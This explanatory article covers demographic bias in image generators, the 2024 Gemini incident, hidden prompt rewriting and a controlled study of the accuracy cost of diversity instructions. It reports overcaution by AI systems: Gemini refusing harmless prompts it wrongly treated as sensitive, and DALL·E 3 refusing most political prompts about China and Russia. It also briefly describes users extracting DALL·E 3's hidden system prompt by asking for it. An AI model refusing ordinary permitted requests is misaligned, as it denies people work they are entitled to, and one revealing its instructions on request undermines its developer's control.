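# Demographic Diversity and Factual Accuracy in Text-to-Image Models

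## How image generators depict people and why developers changed them

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL·E series and its successors inside ChatGPT, Google's Gemini image models, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. When a prompt mentions a person without specifying race or gender, these models tend to depict some groups far more often than others. Demographic skew is this tendency measured against a stated reference distribution, such as the make-up of a country's workforce. Developers have tried to correct it with diversity interventions, which are added instructions, guidance or training meant to vary the race or gender of the people depicted. Some of these corrections ignored context and produced inaccurate pictures, most famously in February 2024, when Gemini's image generator depicted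 Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms.

### From prompt to picture

Image generators learn from very large collections of captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a collection taken from the web that reflects societal stereotypes, according to *How I Met Your Bias* (2025). A text encoder turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion and the DALL·E models then work by diffusion. In training, the developers add random noise to a picture in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to reverse those steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, while the embedding of the prompt guides each step. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt gives a different picture every time. Detecting skew in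 how a model depicts doctors therefore requires many pictures made from the prompt "a doctor", not just one.

Newer commercial systems differ in design. The image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 is autoregressive, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which means that it builds an image piece by piece, basing each piece on the previous ones, much as a chatbot writes text. It is also part of the chat model and can use that model's knowledge. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a later version that can reason and search the web before generating an image. That ought to help with historical subjects, but OpenAI has not shown how much. Neither that document nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, contains any figures on race or gender. Much of the research concerns older systems, including DALL·E 2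 and DALL·E 3, which OpenAI scheduled for retirement on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Findings about those two are therefore mainly of historical interest.

All these designs share a difficulty, because a prompt can mention a doctor without describing one, but a picture of a doctor has to show a face with a skin tone, an age and usually an apparent gender. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves unsaid. The details it adds come from the training data and the training process.

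### Where the skew comes from

Demographic skew in generated images probably comes in part from the web pictures used to train the models. If most pictures with "lawyer" in the caption show men, a model that imitates those pictures will mostly produce male lawyers. Several choices developers make after collecting the data also affect who appears in the images.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that removing sexually explicit pictures from DALL·E 2's training data made the model more biased against showing women, because the filter caught a disproportionate number of pictures of women. Partly for this reason, OpenAI loosened its broadest filters for DALL·E 3. The text encoder also contributes to bias. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts at successive stages of generation, and traced the gender bias in three versions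 of Stable Diffusion to the text embedding, which is produced before the model starts drawing the image. A more speculative explanation, from *A Friendly Face* (2023), is that using feedback from users to tune Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for attractive pictures may have changed who appears in them.

*Stable Bias*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, provides better evidence that the original data are not the only influence on a model's pictures. The researchers tested 11 popular models that other developers had built on Stable Diffusion. Although the models shared this base, the diversity of their pictures differed, apparently depending on the later training each had received.

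Nobody has a clean way to measure how much of a model's bias comes from its training data. *How I Met Your Bias* notes that even the amount of bias in the LAION-5B training dataset is hard to estimate, because web captions do not resemble the prompts that people type. The early audits therefore compared generated images with real-world data, mostly US labour statistics.

### The early measurements

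Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "A photo of the face of" a person in each of ten occupations, generating 100 pictures per occupation. They labeled the pictures using CLIP, the component of Stable Diffusion that links text and images. They averaged CLIP's representations of real photographs of people who identified as White, Black or Asian, one average per group, and gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were White, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. Because CLIP is part of the model being tested, the 99% figure reflects what the model represents as White, which may not match what a viewer would see.

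To avoid labelling faces, Luccioni and colleagues used a captioning program to describe pictures of 146 professions generated by DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, then counted the gendered words. Women accounted for about 20% of the gender-marked captions for DALL·E 2, compared with 47% in labour statistics for the same professions. The researchers acknowledge that the captioning program has its own biases, but they used it for all three models, and DALL·E 2 was still the most skewed.

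This seems to conflict with the earlier paper, in which Bianchi and colleagues reported that DALL·E's pictures of occupations already showed a range of skin tones and both genders because of OpenAI's "guardrails". They based this on examples rather than a count, which may explain the difference. The two teams may also have tested different systems that were both called DALL·E. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts or whether they were using the same model from one day to the next.

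Any such number depends on the reference distribution. A model that drew 56% of its software developers as white would match US labour statistics but would still be skewed relative to equal shares for every group, or to the world's population. OpenAI declines to name a correct balance. That seems right, but "less skewed" then has no meaning until someone specifies a reference distribution.

The prompts matter just as much. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. About a year and a half later, OpenAI reported that the same product produced 90% white people and 86% men on test prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". Most of the people were white in both findings, but the gender majority reversed, presumably because the trial users were asking for different things, though OpenAI had also changed the system in between.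 *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) found a similar pattern in 3,200 pictures made with Google's and OpenAI's image models as they stood in January 2026, using four near-synonyms for "a person" as prompts. About 96% of the faces from each model looked white, but Google's model produced 94% women and OpenAI's 71% men. OpenAI's model produced mostly women when the prompt used the word "someone". Racial imbalance also seems more persistent than gender imbalance in open models. Of the eight that *BiasIG* (2026) tested, all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but weak on racial diversity.

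### Where developers intervene

The argument for reducing stereotypes in generated images rests mainly on scale. Bianchi and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotypical images, real or fake, hardens social categories and predicts discrimination. By 2022, these models were already producing millions of images a day. In response to its DALL·E 3 trial, OpenAI had ChatGPT describe more varied people whenever users did not specify what those people should look like.

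Developers can intervene most easily on the prompt. They append a phrase to the user's request, or have a language model rewrite it (prompt rewriting), before the image model receives it. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical phrase, "from diverse gender / racial groups", adapted from earlier work.

Guidance during generation steers the image without changing the prompt. As the model removes noise, an added signal pushes the result towards or away from a chosen trait. This signal often comes from a second program that scores the unfinished picture. OpenAI used this technique to steer DALL·E 3 away from sexual content, and *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists research methods that apply this kind of guidance to demographic bias.

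Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on selected pictures or towards a chosen target until its defaults shift. In 2025 OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the last stage of training for its new image generator.

Appending a phrase to the prompt is the least precise of these methods, because it adds the same words whatever the picture is about. A language model that rewrites the prompt can in principle take the subject into account, but OpenAI warned in 2023 that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, and early versions did add people to scenes that had none. Fine-tuning and guidance have a similar problem, since a model that has learned to vary race in pictures of doctors may also vary it in pictures of eighteenth-century politicians.

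### Open, explicit and factual prompts

Whether demographic variation is a correction or an error depends on the prompt. "A CEO" is an open prompt because a CEO can be of any race or gender, so no single picture is wrong. The typical fault is under-diversification, which means showing fewer groups than the prompt allows, and it is visible only across many pictures. "A female doctor" is an explicit prompt, so an accurate picture is one that follows the wording. Under OpenAI's approach, a user who specifies the race of a historical figure should get that race, even if that is historically inaccurate.

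The prompt "the Founding Fathers" doesn't mention race or gender, but the facts determine both because the phrase refers to particular men who really lived. Such a prompt looks like one that leaves race and gender open, and a system needs historical information to tell the two apart. A system that fails to do so may commit over-diversification, which means showing groups that the prompt or the facts rule out. Wan and colleagues give the example of DALL·E 3 drawing the Founding Fathers with an inaccurate racial mix after a diversity instruction was added.

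The same paper defines demographic factuality as faithfulness to the real distribution of race or gender among the people in a historical event. In practice, this means how closely the people in the picture match the real people or event named in the prompt. The factuality tax is the loss of demographic factuality that a diversity intervention causes. Many historical events involved people of several groups, and an all-white picture of such an event is as inaccurate as an over-diversified one.

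The line between open and factual prompts is not always clear. "A software developer" doesn't specify an individual, but labour statistics give the demographic proportions of the profession in a given country. Two people can agree that the prompt is open and still disagree about whether a hundred pictures should mirror the workforce or show every group equally often.

This reflects a disagreement about what fairness is. Difference-unaware fairness is the view, or a test based on it, that a model is fair if changing the group doesn't change its output. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" in a loan application should not change the decision. That standard is hard to dispute for loans, but *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that it fails as a general rule because some questions have answers that differ by group. The US military draft, for instance,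 applies to men and not to women. The paper treats Gemini's images of Nazis as one symptom of this failure. It defines difference awareness as the ability to treat groups differently, and contextual awareness as the ability to do so only when the situation calls for it. The link to image generation is somewhat indirect, because a diversity instruction mentions race and so isn't literally blind to it. But the instruction treats every role as equally open to all groups, even though some historical roles were closed to some of them.

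### How researchers read race and gender from a picture

To measure any of this at scale, researchers need a person or a program to label the apparent race and gender of the people in thousands of pictures. Most studies of the conflict between diversity and accuracy use FairFace, a classifier trained on the dataset introduced in *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019). That dataset contains 108,501 Flickr photographs, selected to balance its racial composition. The classifier finds each face in a picture and assigns it one of seven race labels (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino) and one of two gender labels.

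The labels record appearance. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk assigned them by looking at the photographs, and a model trained on those judgements served as a check. Nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identified. This matters less for generated pictures, because the people in them do not exist and have no identity of their own. But a result such as "12% Latino" means only that software that imitates crowd workers' judgements classified 12% of the faces as Latino.

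To measure how often software misreads generated faces, Huang and colleagues took 25 pictures from each of four image models, had three people label them by majority vote, and compared those labels with the software's. FairFace was wrong on 1.87% of gender labels and 19.63% of race labels. DeepFace, which Balestri used for race and gender figures, was wrong on 20.56% and 38.32%. (Huang and colleagues call these figures accuracy in one sentence and error rates in the next, but only error rates fit their decision to use FairFace.) All four percentages fit a total of 107 faces, which would mean FairFace made 21 mistakes on race. With so few faces, its true error rate for race could plausibly be from about 13% to 28%.

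FairFace's gender results are fairly trustworthy, but its race results are much less so. Comparisons are more reliable than absolute levels because, if the classifier makes the same mistakes with and without a diversity instruction, much of the error cancels out when the results are compared. Absolute scores are especially unreliable for group pictures. If FairFace misread the race of each face one time in five, independently, it would have about a two in three chance of reporting at least one person of another race in a historically accurate picture of five white men. The real error rate for white faces may well be lower than the average, but some of what a study counts as historical inaccuracy will be the classifier's mistakes.

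## Systems in public use: the Gemini incident and hidden prompt rewriting

### The Gemini incident

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, formerly Bard, in early February 2024. The feature used the Imagen 2 model and could depict people. About three weeks later, after users had posted many inaccurate pictures, Google stopped the feature from generating images of people.

Reports differ on which posts came first. Quartz described a former Google employee who posted Gemini's pictures of "an Australian woman" and "a German woman" on X and complained that it was hard to get the chatbot to acknowledge white people at all. Brown (2024), in the magazine *Reason*, traced the controversy to @EndWokeness, a popular X account that posted Gemini's results for prompts including "America's Founding Fathers" and "Vikings". Another user asked for a pope and got pictures of a woman and a Black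 man. Another asked for a historically accurate medieval British king and got rulers of several races, including a woman, with text about "striving for historical accuracy and inclusivity". The most notorious pictures were of German soldiers in 1943.

On Wednesday 21 February, Google acknowledged inaccuracies in "some historical image generation depictions". Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that reporters at The Verge tried Gemini that day and got mixed results. When asked for a German soldier from 1943, the mobile app produced what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman, while the desktop version refused to draw German soldiers at all. A request for a US senator from the 1800s produced apparently Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. But "the Founding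 Fathers", one of the prompts that had caused the outcry, produced almost only white men.

Google paused all images of people on Thursday 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation.

Google restored images of people in stages over about a year. In August 2024 it announced a new model, Imagen 3, and early access to pictures of people for paying users, starting in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), but gives no results. Free users waited until about February 2025, when Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that the feature was working on some accounts.

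### Two separate faults

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google's tuning to make Gemini show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...". Raghavan also wrote that the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

The first fault is over-diversification. Raghavan's examples roughly match the distinction between open, explicit and factual prompts. Someone who asks for football players probably wants a range of people, someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and a prompt set in a particular historical context should produce an accurate picture. The second fault, treating an ordinary request as dangerous, produces no picture and therefore no false one. It also needs a different repair,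 because better historical knowledge would help a system that draws Asian women in German uniform but would do little to prevent mistaken refusals.

Users who complained that Gemini would not draw white people often did not distinguish between cases where it drew people of other races and cases where it refused to draw anyone. Some of the refusals reporters encountered on 21 February may have had another cause, since Google was already changing the system and may have temporarily blocked certain subjects.

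Raghavan doesn't explain how the tuning worked. It could have been a hidden instruction, a rewritten prompt, further training of the image model or some combination of these. In The Verge's screenshots, the text above the images of nineteenth-century senators described them as "diverse", which the user had not asked for. The language model that handled the conversation had therefore probably added the idea before Imagen 2 drew anything. This inference rests on a single caption, and Google has not confirmed it.

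### Similar pictures from Meta and Adobe

Two other companies' products soon made the same kind of error. On 1 March 2024, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported tests of Imagine, the image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages. A request for a group of popes produced Black popes, many of the pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group, and "a group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women. Imagine also blocked some words, including "Nazi" and "slave", so prompts containing "Nazi" could not reproduce Gemini's best-known mistake. "Professional American football players" produced only women, which fits the usual explanation less well because a picture of only women is no more varied than a picture of only men.

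Adobe's Firefly made similar errors less than two weeks later. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that prompts similar to those that had failed in Gemini produced Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787, and Black Vikings. When asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man, Firefly drew one, but also drew a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. These extra images contradicted the explicit prompt, a problem Adobe customers had complained about in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini incident. Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events" and conceded that the images were off base.

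The Adobe case helps identify the cause. Adobe trained Firefly on licensed stock pictures and public-domain material, while Meta trained Imagine's underlying model on public Facebook and Instagram pictures. Black soldiers in Nazi uniform are presumably rare in both collections, which suggests that the cause is something the companies added afterwards. Albergotti reads it the same way. A user in the Adobe forum thread *Stop being so woke* suggested instead that Adobe leaves famous faces out of its training data, so Firefly can't match a name such as George Washington to a face and draws a random person. This could explain some of the Founding Fathers, but not the German soldiers, who are not famous individuals, or the old white man, whose race was in the prompt.

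None of this evidence can establish an error rate. People posted the pictures that shocked or amused them, and nobody recorded how many ordinary ones they discarded. Reporters at Semafor and Axios reused prompts that had already gone wrong elsewhere, which is a poor way to measure how common a fault is, though a sensible way to check that it exists. The nearly all-white Founding Fathers that The Verge got show how much Gemini's output could vary, though Google may have altered the system by then.

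Failed attempts to reproduce the posts deserve the same caution. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* advised some scepticism about claims that the problem extended beyond historical figures, partly because the magazine could not replicate them. But the only test it describes took place on the Thursday morning, when Gemini was refusing every image request, so the failure is very weak evidence against those claims.

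### One prompt, followed through the pipeline

Prompt rewriting is the step where outsiders can most easily see instructions about race and gender enter a commercial system. For example, a research team sent DALL·E 3 the prompt "a family" in January 2025. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) print the rewritten prompt in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*.

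The system first passes the user's words to a language model, along with hidden instructions from the developer, called a system prompt. Users extracted the instructions for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT by asking for them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* judged the text genuine because different accounts got the same wording. A passage quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* tells the language model to specify the descent and gender of each person in the picture.

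The language model then writes a new prompt. In this case it expanded the two words to about ninety, describing a family of five at a picnic. The mother is East Asian, the father is Caucasian, and their children are a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. OpenAI may have changed its instructions between the leak and January 2025, but a rule that assigns a descent to each person separately would produce a family like this. The wording of such a rule doesn't account for family members usually being related.

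The image model receives only the rewritten prompt. If that prompt asks for five people from five groups, a model that follows instructions more faithfully is more likely to draw them, even though the user didn't specify any groups. Developers who use the system through its programming interface (API) can read the rewritten prompt, but people using the website usually see only the picture.

The same procedure causes errors in a factual prompt if the language model doesn't account for what is historically known about the people described. "A German soldier in 1943" contains no word for race, so a rule that fills in missing races will add one. OpenAI's instructions did contain a safeguard. The fuller text in The Decoder's *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder* calls for choices "grounded in reality" and for respect for the intent of the original prompt. But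 its example of such a choice is that the people in a given occupation should not all have the same gender or race, which is good guidance for present-day doctors but would produce inaccurate images of US senators of the 1800s.

Some facts are unavailable to any prompt rewriter. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, a developer building a journaling application had asked for a picture of a childhood memory, with the family standing by a cornfield in the early 1990s. The developer complained that the API had added Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian and Black people to the scene. Like the Founding Fathers, the family members were real people, but no language model could have looked up their race, so the best it could do was add nothing about it.

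Prompt rewriting only partly controls what appears in the picture. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt began with "a diverse group", but when they asked for "rich people", the rewrite did not mention diversity. The leaked rules may explain the difference, because they allowed the word "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. Yet slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures of "a group of rich people" showed any diversity of skin tone. For "a successful person", none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed a young man who appeared to be white. The image model introduced this skew after the prompts had been rewritten.

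An added word can also change how people it was not meant to describe look. In one of OpenAI's tests, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. Calling the guitarist Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, while calling him African had no such effect.

Prompt rewriting also has drawbacks unrelated to race. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,891 participants tried to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting reduced its advantage by 58%. The longer prompts that help users with a vague idea hinder those who know exactly what the picture should contain.

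### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI announced its first intervention of this kind in July 2022, for DALL·E 2. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI did not explain the technique, beyond saying that it worked at the level of the whole system, and did not say whether the pictures remained accurate.

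If hidden prompt rewriting checked only whether a prompt lacked demographic terms, it could not distinguish prompts about people whose demographics are known from prompts that leave demographics open. This weakness embarrassed Google in 2024, when Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of people.

The DALL·E 3 system card of October 2023 described the rewriting step much more openly. OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how closely they matched the behaviour it wanted, on a scale where only the differences between scores are meaningful. The system scored 60.8 with no mitigation. Improving the hidden instructions raised this to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step, by a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the job, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched the simpler 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. The card doesn't state whether any of the test prompts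 were historical, so the gap may have had little to do with historical accuracy.

Outsiders discovered a more rigid rule around the same time. According to Popular AI, Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben described instructions that Leben had extracted in December 2023. These required the language model to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule had disappeared a month later, before the Gemini incident. Equal probability is also a reference distribution, though an unusual one, since it matches no country's population and hardly any historical event.

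OpenAI's March 2025 document on GPT-4o's image generator contains the first published test aimed at the Gemini problem, in a section headed "Ahistorical and Unrealistic Bias". The software developer Willison thought Google's missteps inspired the section. The test uses prompts for which everyone pictured should share the same attributes, and the score is how often they do. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and the new model 97%, which OpenAI regards as close to the most the test can measure.

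Diversity on open prompts rose at the same time. In images of one person, the share who looked white fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with the new model. For 85% of such prompts, 20 attempts produced people of more than one race, up from 52%. These results fit Albergotti's prediction that models that understand language better would come closer to solving the problem, but they are fairly weak evidence that a developer can improve accuracy and diversity at once. The two systems differ in almost every respect, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell what produced the improvement. OpenAI also does not say how many prompts the accuracy test contained, and it published only two of them, "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The second has no factual answer and rewards the model for reproducing a stereotype. And since every answer the test counts as correct is a demographically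 uniform group, the test can't detect when a model leaves Black soldiers out of a battle in which they fought.

Later documents disclose less. OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes how the company checks prompts and finished pictures for sexual, violent, hateful and other prohibited content. It does not mention prompt rewriting or repeat the test for ahistorical pictures. OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists the card's topics as capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Popular AI reported in November 2026 that one of OpenAI's APIs still revises image prompts automatically and returns the revised text, so developers can inspect it.

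### An audit of the rewriting step

Urman and colleagues needed that returned text for their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, which separates clichés introduced by the language model from those introduced by the image model. Earlier audits looked only at finished pictures, where the two can't be told apart. WORLDVIEW starts from 280 short descriptions of everyday subjects, such as "a living room", across 14 areas of life that include housing, politics, religion and work. Each description appears once in English with no country named and again in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

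The researchers sent all of them to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and kept the rewritten prompts. They collected the Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 sets in March and April 2026. They measured two things about the text. The first, markedness, is how far the rewritten prompt for a place lies from the rewritten prompt for the same subject with no place named. It is calculated as one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, so identical texts score 0. The United States scored lowest on all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, while Finland reached 0.47 on DALL·E 3. A living room in Finland ought to differ from one in Texas, so a high score is not in itself a fault. But the pattern suggests that when a prompt names no place, the rewriters write something close to an American scene.

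The other measure, flattening, captures repetition. It averages the share of words added for a place that are distinctive of that place and the share of prompts that receive at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. At least one of their top ten words, which include "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts, whatever the subject. Other places received equally familiar details, such as pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt and sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico. For the prompt "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL·E 3's rewriter placed the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala in the foreground.

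The audit's findings concern cultural stereotypes. It includes no historical events and does not check anyone's race or gender against a record, so it can't show how often rewriting puts the wrong people into historical scenes. It does show that rewriting can add too much variety or too little. DALL·E 3's rewriter gave a family five different ancestries when the prompt named no place, while the rewriters tended to reduce a whole country to stereotypes when the prompt named one. Removing every instruction about diversity would not fix the stereotyping.

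The most valuable part of the study is a controlled comparison. Urman and colleagues gave English prompts naming the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or India, along with GPT-Image's rewritten versions, to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two downloadable models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. The image model and its settings stayed the same within each pair, so any consistent difference between the pictures had to come from the text. A third model described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

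The rewritten prompts produced more clichés. On Flux, the word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in the descriptions of 12% of the British pictures made from original prompts and 40% of those made from rewritten ones. The share of Australian pictures with deserts rose from zero to 14%. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 on Flux. (Some individual scores in this part exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two fractions. The researchers seem to have added the fractions here, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, but the increases are still valid.) India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and dhotis even when the prompt had not been rewritten.

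This identifies a cause, which posted screenshots cannot do. However, the claim is secure for only a fairly small part of the audit, covering four English-speaking settings and a later check on Switzerland. The researchers used one rewriter, a small language model they chose, GPT-5.4-nano. The pictures came from substitute models because nobody outside the companies can switch off rewriting in DALL·E 3 or Imagen 4. Rewriting is also only one source of the clichés. Across the three commercial systems, between a third and a half of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts, and the rest presumably came mainly from the image models.

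The audit also found a problem similar to Gemini's second fault, over-caution. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and half of those about Russia, even after repeated attempts, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none. Over-caution, like over-diversification, can therefore affect some groups of people much more than others, and an average refusal rate would hide this difference.

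Urman and colleagues' method depends on companies returning the rewritten prompt. They had planned to include a system from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but around March 2026, before they could collect any data, its API began returning an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt.

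## A controlled experiment: diversity instructions and historical events

In July 2024, five months after the Gemini incident, Wan and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an experiment that measured how much diversity instructions reduce accuracy. Neither the posted screenshots nor the audit of prompt rewriting had measured this. The researchers asked two image models for pictures of people at historical events, asked again with a diversity instruction added to the prompt, and compared both sets of pictures with a record of who was there. They introduced the term "factuality tax" and named their test DoFaiR, short for DemOgraphic FActualIty Representation. They could not include Gemini because Google had disabled its ability to generate pictures of people.

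### Building the historical records

DoFaiR has 756 records, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each record lists an event, a group of participants, the dominant race or gender in that group, and every race or gender present in it.

The researchers used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main language model, to list historical events. They combined 11 periods between 1700 and 2024 with six parts of the world and either FairFace's seven races or its two genders. For each combination, they asked GPT-4o for ten famous events in which most participants were of the given race or gender, and for three groups of participants in each event. This gave 3,809 entries on race and 3,932 on gender. Generating images for every entry would have cost too much, so they kept at most two per combination.

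GPT-4o then wrote search queries about each group of participants, such as whether any of them were Black. A search program collected matching passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o read them and labelled the participants' races or genders, citing the text that supported each label. The researchers discarded unsupported labels and entries whose wording revealed the answer ("Female" followed by a role). They kept one entry per event and sampled equally from the six parts of the world.

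The first step requires events that may not exist. It is hard to think of ten famous events in early eighteenth-century South America in which most participants were Southeast Asian, and a language model asked for them may distort the facts or invent events. The later steps seem to have corrected or removed many such proposals. GPT-4o received the same request for every race, but White is a dominant race in 272 of the 600 final records and Latino in only 60.

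Two student volunteers checked a sample of 100 race records and 30 gender records and judged about 93% of the labels correct. They agreed on every race label, probably because both were mainly comparing GPT-4o's answer with the passages it had cited, and searched further only when those passages were not enough. Their review is a good check on whether GPT-4o read Wikipedia correctly, but a weaker one on whether Wikipedia mentions everyone who was present. If the article leaves out a small group of participants, DoFaiR treats the group as absent and gives a lower score to a picture that correctly includes it.

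Errors in the records affect the comparison less than they affect the scores, because the same errors apply to pictures made with and without the instruction.

### The two instructions and the four measures

In the plain prompt, Wan and colleagues asked for an image "depicting faces of the representative people among" the participants in the event. They then added one of two instructions. They adapted the first, "from diverse racial groups", from Bianchi and colleagues. They took the second, "if all individuals can be a {group} irrespective of their skin color or races", from a 2022 paper by Hritik Bansal and colleagues. The gender versions replace "racial" and "races" with "gender" and "genders".

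FairFace labelled the race and gender of each face, and the researchers scored each picture against its record. As an invented example, suppose a record lists both White and Black delegates at a conference, with White as the dominant race. The model draws six delegates, and FairFace labels three of them East Asian, two White and one Latino.

Dominant demographic accuracy (DDA) is the share of the seven race labels that the picture correctly shows as dominant or not dominant. The picture wrongly shows East Asian as dominant and White as not dominant. The other five labels are right, so DDA is 5/7, or 71%.

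Involved demographic accuracy (IDA) is the share of labels that the picture correctly shows as present or absent. The picture correctly includes White people and leaves out Indian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people. It wrongly includes East Asian and Latino people and wrongly leaves out Black people. Four of the seven labels are correct, so IDA is 4/7, or 57%.

Factual diversity divergence (FDD) is the number of races in the picture minus the number in the record, divided by seven. Here it is (3 − 2)/7, or about 14%. A positive score means the picture shows too many races, and a negative score means it shows too few. A score of zero means the number is right, but the races themselves may still be wrong. For example, a picture of Indian and Latino delegates would have an FDD of zero even though every delegate's race would be wrong.

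The fourth measure, the involved demographic F-1 score (IDF), combines one score for the groups that were present with another for the groups that were absent. False additions and omissions lower both scores. In the results for race, IDF tracks IDA almost exactly, so it adds little information.

### What happened to the pictures

The models were DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. All figures in the table are percentages. Higher is better for DDA and IDA, and closer to zero is better for FDD.

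| Model and measure | No instruction | "from diverse … groups" | "irrespective of …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, race: DDA | 77.38 | 72.29 | 72.15 |
| DALL·E 3, race: IDA | 64.90 | 56.63 | 56.39 |
| DALL·E 3, race: FDD | 18.98 | 28.44 | 31.01 |
| Stable Diffusion, race: DDA | 78.23 | 76.06 | 77.41 |
| Stable Diffusion, race: IDA | 63.70 | 58.56 | 60.79 |
| DALL·E 3, gender: DDA | 82.84 | 81.12 | 81.33 |
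| DALL·E 3, gender: IDA | 78.36 | 71.68 | 69.72 |
| DALL·E 3, gender: FDD | 5.22 | 21.33 | 21.13 |
| Stable Diffusion, gender: DDA | 84.62 | 81.12 | 82.26 |
| Stable Diffusion, gender: IDA | 71.79 | 71.68 | 70.65 |
| Stable Diffusion, gender: FDD | 16.03 | 21.33 | 20.32 |

The instructions lowered DALL·E 3's IDA for race from 64.90% to about 56.5% and raised its FDD from 18.98% to about 29.7%. The paper gives no margins of error, but with around 600 pictures per condition, a fall of more than eight points in IDA is too large to attribute to chance.

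The most useful statement of the factuality tax that DoFaiR supports is probably the change in the number of false and missing races per picture, which can be calculated from these percentages. IDA depends on the number of false races plus the number of missing ones, and FDD on the number of false races minus the number of missing ones, so together they determine both. Without an instruction, the average DALL·E 3 picture contained 1.89 races that should not have been there and lacked 0.56 that should have been. With an instruction, it contained 2.56 false races and lacked 0.48. The instructions therefore added about two false races for every three pictures and restored a missing race in about one picture in twelve.

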